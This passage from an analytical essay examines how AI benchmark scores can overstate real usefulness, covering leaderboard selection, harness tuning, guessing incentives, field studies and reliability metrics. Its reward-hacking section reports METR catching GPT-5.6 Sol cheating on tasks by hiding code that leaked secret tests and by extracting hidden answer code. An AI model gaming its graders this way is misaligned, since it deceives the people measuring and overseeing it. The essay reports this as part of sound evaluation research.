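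LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the gain does not establish any change in Arena ratings. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between the two. But a correlation across models in general may not hold for a model tuned towards ArenaHard, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. The experiment shows that training can double a narrow score with little general improvement, but not how much of any published Arena rating came about this way.

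### Testing many variants in private

Before a release, a developer can enter several versions of its model in the Arena anonymously, wait for the votes and publish only the version it prefers. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and 10 from Google. The public never sees the scores of the unpublished versions, just as it does not see the benchmarks that developers omit from announcements.

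Even if all the versions a developer tests are equally good, the highest rating will be above their average because of luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with models from four other companies or laboratories ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap and that the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that sees the ratings before choosing can always pick the copy that scored higher by chance.

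This advantage depends on the number of versions tested and the amount of noise in their scores. On average, the highest score among 2 equally good versions is 0.6 standard deviations above their mean, among 10 about 1.5, and among 27 about 2.0. The experiment's margins of error, roughly ±21 points, imply a standard deviation of about 11 points. Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would then add about 21 points, enough to raise the expected chance of winning a vote from 50% to 53%.

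LMArena's estimate is lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it expects the advantage to disappear as new votes arrive. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggest larger effects, but the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena points out that such figures depend on the assumed variation between versions.

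New votes correct for luck, but a version that suits Arena voters particularly well keeps its advantage. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions were rated 1097 and 1059, a gap that noise alone probably doesn't explain. LMArena sees this kind of selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is true if the votes reflect what the model's users need. But if they partly reflect a taste for, say, longer or more cheerful answers, the developer has selected for that too.

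Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thinks LMArena's first response missed the main problem, which is that developers could enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw the ones that did badly. This rewards gaming and hides how often their attempts fail. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tests more than 10 models in parallel, it will mark ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. The new votes would correct scores inflated by luck, but the withdrawn scores would remain unpublished.

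### Reward hacking

A model can also inflate its score during the test itself by reward hacking, which means exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Training can encourage this, because a program that rewards passing results gives an undetected exploit the same reward as a real solution.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

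METR calculated the model's 50% horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or more than 13 months of progress at the recent rate of one doubling every 89 days. The upper end of the interval for the 71-hour figure is more than five years of full-time work.

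Each rule has a bias. Counting cheating as failure understates ability if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for breaking the test. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions could give the same model a different horizon.

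Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond other leading models. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because METR relied on the trend, a forecaster can't use its conclusion as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

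OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which can reveal attempts to exploit a test. But METR could apply its rules only to cheating it detected, so any exploit it missed would count as a success.

### Tuning the harness

Developers can tune the harness as well as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness with OpenAI's own memory features added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, but changing the harness can also have almost no effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in both OpenAI's web app and Epoch's usual harness, though it did not solve exactly the same problems in each.

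Whether such a gain is inflation depends on whether the harness also helps on other tasks. Better memory management may help with many long tasks, and customers can use it too, but instructions written around one benchmark's quirks help only on that benchmark. Running the same model in both harnesses on unrelated tasks would show whether the gain carries over.

Keeping the harness constant makes comparisons fairer, but evaluators improve their harnesses over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", says that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness for these tasks in February 2026. Unless an evaluator reruns older models after such an upgrade, part of the next rise in scores may come from the new harness.

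### Why scoring only correct answers rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks encourage models to state falsehoods confidently, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". In one example, they asked an AI model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

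Benchmarks usually give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average. Guessing never lowers a model's expected score, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader that scores answers on a scale, and may give partial credit for "I don't know".

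When a benchmark counts only correct answers, guessing can change which model looks better. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 8 of the 40 right and scores 68, although it has given 32 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if they are more than some fraction t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

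p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

On average, a model gains by answering only when its confidence, p, is above the stated threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper incorrectly gives 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. With a 1-point penalty, an answer with a 20% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average. The guessing model in the example then falls from 68 points to 36, while the cautious model keeps its 60.

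Guessing raises scores but makes them grow more slowly as a model learns more. If the guessing model later knows 90 of 100 answers instead of 60 and still guesses the rest with 20% accuracy, its score rises from 68 to 92. It gains only 24 points for 30 more known answers because it has fewer questions left to guess. If a developer instead taught the original guessing model to admit uncertainty, its score would drop from 68 to 60 even though it had stopped making errors, which could lower a forecast based on its scores.

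The bonus is larger when the answers are easier to guess. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time. FrontierMath also gives 0 points for both a wrong answer and no answer, but a blind guess at the solution to a research problem will almost never succeed.

### The case for a general factor

Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. Models that are better at mathematics are usually also better at programming and at answering science questions. If optimising for individual tests explained most of the measured progress in AI, a model would instead do well on the tests its developer had worked on and badly on others. The correlation between benchmarks suggests a general factor, one underlying ability that influences performance on all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this correlation.

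Models have specialities, but these are small compared with the overall rise in scores. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra is 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but 3 points behind on a version built from software engineering benchmarks. This 5-point swing equals about four months of progress at the index's recent pace. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by about 41 points. Tricks that worked on only one or two benchmarks could not produce a rise of that size across so many.

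The correlation between benchmark scores is weaker evidence against inflation that affects all the benchmarks. Newer models have usually had more training than older ones, so almost any two scores that rise over time will correlate. If every developer trains for all the popular benchmarks, inflation could itself look like a general factor.

Held-out problems can help show whether a developer's access to a benchmark inflated its score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 accessible ones (11%) in at least one of two runs. If training on the accessible problems had raised the score, we would expect a higher success rate on those problems. With only eight solved problems, the comparison can't rule out a modest effect,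 and the two groups may not have been equally difficult.

SWE-bench Pro provides similar but rougher evidence. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination there than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix word for word. Yet the best pass rate rose by 57 points in eight months. Memorised answers probably explain little of that rise, although the broken tasks and training on similar problems may explain some of it.

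### Do gains concentrate near the training data?

If developers mainly taught models to handle familiar kinds of task, models should do better than expected on tasks that resemble their training data. A researcher with access to METR's task data tested this by having GPT-5.4 explore each task and rate it on about 25 features, including how closely it resembled typical training tasks, whether an agent could check its own score with little effort, and whether known methods were enough to solve it. The researcher then compared four recent models' success rates with those METR's curve predicts for tasks of the same length.

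The results were mostly null. Three features the researcher had chosen in advance as the most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what the researcher expected. Among the other features, only whether known methods were sufficient had a statistically significant effect, and only barely, on one of three measures. After reading many records of the models' work, the researcher still suspects that the models do best on tasks that are close to their training data and tasks where they can improve a solution step by step.

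The null result is evidence against a strong concentration within METR's suite, but the test would easily have missed a moderate one. The human times behind the predictions are imprecise, and METR scores cheating as failure even when the model could have done the task honestly. If training raised performance equally on all software tasks that a program can grade, comparing tasks within the suite would not reveal it.

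### How much inflation would change a forecast

Inflation that lengthened every model's time horizon by the same factor would not change the doubling time, and neither would a constant error in the human completion times. If the inflation were larger for newer models, measured progress would be faster than real progress.

At the recent rate, the measured horizon doubles every 89 days, or about 8.2 times in two years. For real progress to be only half as fast, inflation would have to grow by a factor of about 17 over those two years, accounting for 4.1 of the doublings. If inflation grew only by a factor of 2, the true doubling time would be 101 days.

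The measured case of contamination is far too small to have such an effect. GPT-5.2 may have gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified from it. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for typical models on METR's tasks, 6 points near a score of 80% correspond to a time horizon about 1.5 times as long, or less than two months of progress at the recent rate. The gain from choosing whichever of many private variants happens to score highest is also small, and it disappears when evaluators collect new data.

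Reward hacking could greatly inflate measured time horizons. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success instead of failure multiplies its horizon by at least 24. METR usually doesn't count detected cheating as success, so cheating could distort its trend by a comparable amount only if a great deal went undetected, and much more in recent models than in earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate of cheating makes this a more serious concern for new measurements than for older ones.

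The effect of training on tasks that resemble the tests is the hardest to bound. Held-out problems can show whether a model memorised particular answers, but they are usually of the same kind as the public ones. A model that was very good at mathematics problems with a single checkable answer, and at little else, would do equally well on both sets.

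## Where benchmark success and useful work part

A benchmark score can overstate how useful a model is even without contamination, lucky selection or cheating. Most benchmark tasks are better specified, easier to check and more self-contained than the work people are paid to do.

### How benchmark tasks differ from work

A benchmark task normally states everything its solution must do, but a manager might ask only for a faster checkout page and expect the programmer to find out which browsers it must support. If a model doesn't notice that it lacks information, its score on fully specified tasks will overstate its usefulness in such a job. HiL-Bench tests whether agents recognise gaps in their instructions and ask about them. The best score is 80%, and GPT-6 Astra gets 65%, according to the leaderboards of Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmarking arm. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, which tests programming,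 three models score above 99%. The two tests measure different things, but the scores suggest that agents are better at doing fully specified tasks than at noticing what their instructions leave out.

Benchmark scores also overstate usefulness because an automatic grader can check only what its designer could express as a program. Code may pass every test and still lack documentation, or be so tangled that nobody wants to maintain it.

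Benchmark designers also remove many of the obstacles around a task. CRUX, a group of researchers who test agents on real-world jobs, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks test the coding, but CRUX's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* points out that publishing an app involves many other steps, such as signing it. A coding benchmark therefore overstates the usefulness of an agent that codes well but gets stuck on those steps.

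Benchmarks can understate usefulness too. They usually give the agent no feedback and count a nearly finished job as a failure. At work, a colleague can point out a missing file or finish the last tenth of the job. A score can therefore overstate how many jobs AI could take over while understating how many it could speed up.

### Code that passes its tests

METR has measured how much the choice of grader matters by having people judge code that automatic tests had already graded. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of its runs. METR had estimated a time horizon of about one hour for this model, so its pass rate on the automatic tests was about as expected.

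METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one did not do the task correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. The passing code was therefore useful, but less so than its test results suggested. The sample is tiny, and a researcher at METR warned readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously.

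A larger study followed, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code that maintainers review before merging. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 pull requests by five AI models, without telling them which ones came from AI.

Maintainers differ in taste, so METR also gave them 47 pull requests that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. The models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI submissions that pass the tests, even allowing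 for the noise in their decisions.

The gap looks larger when measured in time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the grader's scores and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, a difference of more than two and a half doublings.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything the automatic tests rejected. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had wrongly rejected a solution. But OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests on many of the benchmark's hardest tasks, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller than METR's figure.

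The study gives much weaker evidence on whether the gap is growing. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon rose from 4 to 50 minutes by the grader's standard but only from 2 to 8 minutes by the maintainers'. But SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, which makes horizons hard to estimate. METR's 95% interval for the maintainers' doubling time runs from 158 months longer than the grader's to 2 months shorter.

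The models also had only one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems. The result is strong evidence that passing the tests doesn't make code ready to use, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses human evaluators instead of automatic grading. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* reports that the freelancers earned $143,991 in total and that the median project took about 11.5 hours. The evaluators compare an agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's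 work at least as good.

When the index launched, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of the 240. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83%, a difference of one project, and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%, according to Scale Labs. Fable 5.1 also scores 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, so a forecaster could conclude that it can do nearly all software engineering work or that it fails at about four fifths of paid projects, depending on which leaderboard they used.

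The automation rate is low but has risen more than eightfold, perhaps partly because of better harnesses. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports running Fable 5, which scored 15.8%, in Anthropic's own coding harness with an added tool for operating graphical programs. A second agent criticised each piece of work before submission. Each project had up to 24 hours and a budget of $150. The post gives no scores for earlier models in the new setup, so how much the harness contributed is unknown.

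The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, and the results show how automatic grading can distort a trend. It tuned the judge until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 a pass rate of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it put Opus 4.8's pass rate at almost six times that of the earlier group, compared with two and a half times under human evaluation.

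Such errors can happen because agents lack the skills to check the work. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this.

METR's time horizon would be almost meaningless for the index's mixture of work, because agents succeed no less often on projects that took freelancers longer, and some models succeed slightly more often. The agents still cannot transcribe music, which a professional can sometimes do quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours.

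### Open-ended research

A freelance project comes with a brief that says what the client wants, but researchers also have to decide what would count as a good answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not find or recall the original answers.

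Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and rented graphics processors for its experiments. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the harness that the researchers fixed. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

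Their research judgement was much worse. One agent planned at least 36 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents abandoned their more ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and each spent less than half its credit. In fifteen rounds of review, a separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to rethink the experiments.

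The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the questions, which could have made their scores harsher. However, the AI reviewer also rejected the papers, and another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, reproduced nearly all the same failures. Two questions are still a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues also do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a fixed metric, which agents already do well.

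OpenAI's research tasks cover a wider range of work, and its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026. However, Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the 80% horizon stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. The two claims cover different periods, but both could be true even of the same models. If the 80% horizon stays at 15 minutes while success on three-hour tasks rises from 23% to 46%, the 50% horizon grows from just under an hour to about 2.3 hours by METR's formula. The agents would then complete many more long tasks, but the length of task they can complete 80% of the time would not have increased.

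### What happened when developers used AI

Field studies measure whether AI changes what people produce. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI tools, although the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (2025), METR's Joel Becker attributes this conflict to what each measurement rewards. If most AI code needs repairs before anyone can merge it, a high benchmark pass rate may not save much time.

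The trial is weak evidence about current tools, and METR has found it hard to repeat. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers' expectations about where AI would save time affected which work entered the study. If developers hold back the tasks where they expect AI to help most, a trial will understate the speed-up. Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time a single task takes no longer measures how much they get done.

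More recent studies count output instead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and removed the company-wide trend by using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

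A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with further use. By April 2026, ten months after the announcement, output per developer had nearly doubled. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and encouraged staff to experiment, so He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

The company used merged pull requests as both its target and its measure of success, which made the measure vulnerable to Goodhart's law. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers later undid changes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring about quality, although some defects may take longer to appear.

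Much of the extra code that developers produce with AI tools never becomes a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar users from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to code). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

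Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by human work that AI doesn't replace, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong the limit is:

Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

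Y is finished output, X is the amount of code and H is human effort on the later steps. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If X and H both start at 1, Y also starts at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises finished output by only 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but an elasticity this low limits output whatever the weights are.

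### Weak models, missing context or slow organisations

A common objection to such studies is that they test AI that newer systems have since surpassed. This is a good objection to METR's trial, which used early-2025 tools, and to its study of maintainers, whose newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is weaker against the Remote Labor Index, where current leading models still fail almost four fifths of the projects.

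METR's code studies used basic harnesses, which may explain part of the gap. Poor harnesses are less likely to explain the gap on the Remote Labor Index, where agents had professional software, ample time and a critic. Kirgis and colleagues also got similar results when they ran a second model in its developer's own harness.

Slow organisations probably explain much of the gap in the field studies. The company that He and colleagues followed had capable tools long before its output doubled, and developers' gains grew with their experience of using AI. A release delayed by human review is weak evidence of how well a model codes. But organisations review code partly because they can't trust it unchecked. If agents became reliable enough to need less review, this bottleneck would shrink, so unreliable models cause some of the delay that looks organisational.

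The effect of missing context is hard to isolate. He et al. found large gains in newer code repositories and almost none in old ones. This could be because agents can't read unwritten knowledge about old code, but old code may also be harder to change. For its 2025 study, METR chose projects whose developers discuss their work publicly and checked that the tasks required no private information. Missing context is therefore unlikely to explain the poor documentation and formatting METR found in the agent's work.

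Failed submissions in the launch results of the Remote Labor Index had different kinds of faults, and one submission could have several. Of these submissions, 45.6% were below a professional standard, which suggests a lack of skill. Technical faults such as corrupt or empty files affected 17.6%, and these look more like lapses, since the agents can normally save a file. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same errors of research judgement in run after run, which points to a missing ability. Both final papers also exceeded the page limit, although the agents had explicit instructions about length.

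Reviewers can't tell from a single submission whether an agent is unreliable or lacks the capability. An agent that leaves out the documentation once might include it on the next attempt, or might never include it without a reminder.

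## How reliability is measured and how far it lags behind accuracy

Running an agent on the same task several times shows whether it is unreliable or lacks the ability. Researchers summarise repeated runs in several ways, and how far reliability lags behind average success depends heavily on the one they choose.

### pass@k and pass^k

The two most common summaries are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, then for five attempts

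pass@5 = 1 − 0.2^5 = 99.97%

pass^5 = 0.8^5 = 33%

pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a correct result and throw the others away, such as a search for a proof that a program can check. pass^k suits work where every failure reaches a customer.

The calculation describes a whole benchmark only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. Real agents usually fall somewhere between that extreme and the opposite one, in which an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. The table shows both extremes and a case in between:

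| Agent with 80% average success on 100 tasks | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves 60 tasks, has a 50% chance on the other 40 | 98.8% | 61% |
| Always solves 80 tasks, never solves the other 20 | 80% | 80% |

Tran-Truong and Le (2026) show in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* that, in general, anything that makes attempts at the same task turn out alike raises pass^k and lowers pass@k, even if average success stays the same. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of the tasks. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only 2% of them. A substantial share of its successes must therefore have come from tasks it could do fairly reliably.

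*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate both measures. For example, eight runs form 28 pairs. If an agent succeeds in six of the eight, both runs succeed in 15 of the pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. The estimate assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, which is false if the agent deletes a file that a later attempt needs.

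Either estimate requires at least k runs of each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many studies that report only average success, often from a single run. A single run of each task can't show how often the agent would succeed twice in a row.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, and an agent may meet requests and conditions that its designers did not specify.

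The team, at Princeton University, instead looked for properties that engineers check in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. It settled on four:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well its success rate holds up when the wording of a task, the format of the data or the behaviour of its tools changes.
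- Predictability is how well its stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Rabanser and colleagues divided these into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact on the web and combining it with figures from a spreadsheet. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers who want to change a booking or get a refund. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

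Each agent attempted every task five times. To test robustness, the team had GPT-4o reword the tasks in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. The team also changed data formats and made some tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the records for broken rules.

### How the consistency score works

The main measure of consistency, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

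(2p − 1)^2

where p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)^2.

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
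| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails a task in all five runs scores as high for consistency as one that succeeds in all five. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because an employer can give people the tasks that an agent always fails. But it makes the score a poor measure of progress. If a new model succeeds in four of five runs at a task that its predecessor always failed, the score falls from 1 to 0.36.

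An early preprint of the study used a faulty version of the formula that gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, explains the correction. The team also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers in a file stored with the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and it blocked both for the final version. The preprint's figures are therefore not comparable with the ones below.

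### What improved and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of development brought only small improvements in overall reliability, while accuracy (the average success rate) rose steadily. The tracker's scores, averaged over both benchmarks, show which parts of reliability improve with accuracy:

| Average score | Four least accurate agents | Four most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
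| Accuracy | 29% | 78% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 82% | 97% |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The team reports safety separately so that good scores elsewhere can't hide rare but severe failures.

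A rise of 49 points in accuracy and a rise of 0.13 in reliability are on different scales, so comparing them directly proves little. It is fairer to compare how far each score is from perfect. The most accurate agents fail 69% less often than the least accurate ones, but their reliability scores are only 47% closer to perfect. Reliability still lags, though by less than the raw scores suggest.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved most. An agent that is 70% confident about every task and succeeds on 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On GAIA, discrimination has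 not noticeably improved, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones. On τ-bench, it has generally improved, but for most models, keeping only the most confident results still works no better than keeping a random selection.

The newest models also break far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation on τ-bench. This finding depends on GPT-4o's judgments of the records, and those judgments may be wrong.

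Most models coped well with failing tools, but the test was mild. The team's software disrupted 20% of tool calls, then retried each one up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. This implies that only about 2% of all calls returned a fault to the agent. Rewording the tasks separated the models more clearly, with agents keeping between 76% and 96% of their original success rates.

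Reliability also depends on the kind of work. GPT-5.5's consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools and rules makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent searching the open web can go wrong in many more ways. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

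### Consistent failure and consistent success

The lack of progress in reliability on GAIA is partly because the outcome consistency metric counts consistent failure as reliability. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, an agent with 20.0% accuracy scores 0.72 on this metric, slightly higher than the 0.70 scored by an agent with 71.5% accuracy.

Their pass^2 scores are very different. With five runs per task, the share of pairs of runs in which both succeed follows from the other two scores:

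pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency)

This gives a pass^2 of 11% for the weaker agent and 62% for the stronger one, assuming that both scores come from the same runs. Dividing pass^2 by accuracy gives the chance that a success is repeated, which is 56% for the weaker agent and 87% for the stronger one. The weaker agent is consistent mainly because it fails many tasks every time. For someone who needs tasks done, the stronger agent is much more reliable.

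The test conditions may also have hidden some progress. The team set the models' randomness to zero where possible, but it couldn't do this for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The six reasoning models in the study were all released in December 2024 or later. Newer models were therefore more likely to run with some randomness, which may have made them look less consistent than the older ones.

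The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and 26 tasks is a small sample. It gives strong evidence that agents remain unreliable, because even the most accurate ones often fail tasks they can do. Its evidence that reliability has hardly improved is weaker and depends on counting consistent failure as reliability.

### Whether greater capability is enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. To the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable, they reply that this holds for perfect accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be fully confident every time.

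How narrowly average accuracy limits the possible values of pass^5 depends on how high the accuracy is. For a given average accuracy, pass^5 is lowest when the agent is equally likely to solve every task and highest when it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible pass^5 | Highest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

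An agent with 99% accuracy fails too rarely to be very inconsistent, but an accuracy of 80% is only weak evidence of whether an agent can repeat its successes.

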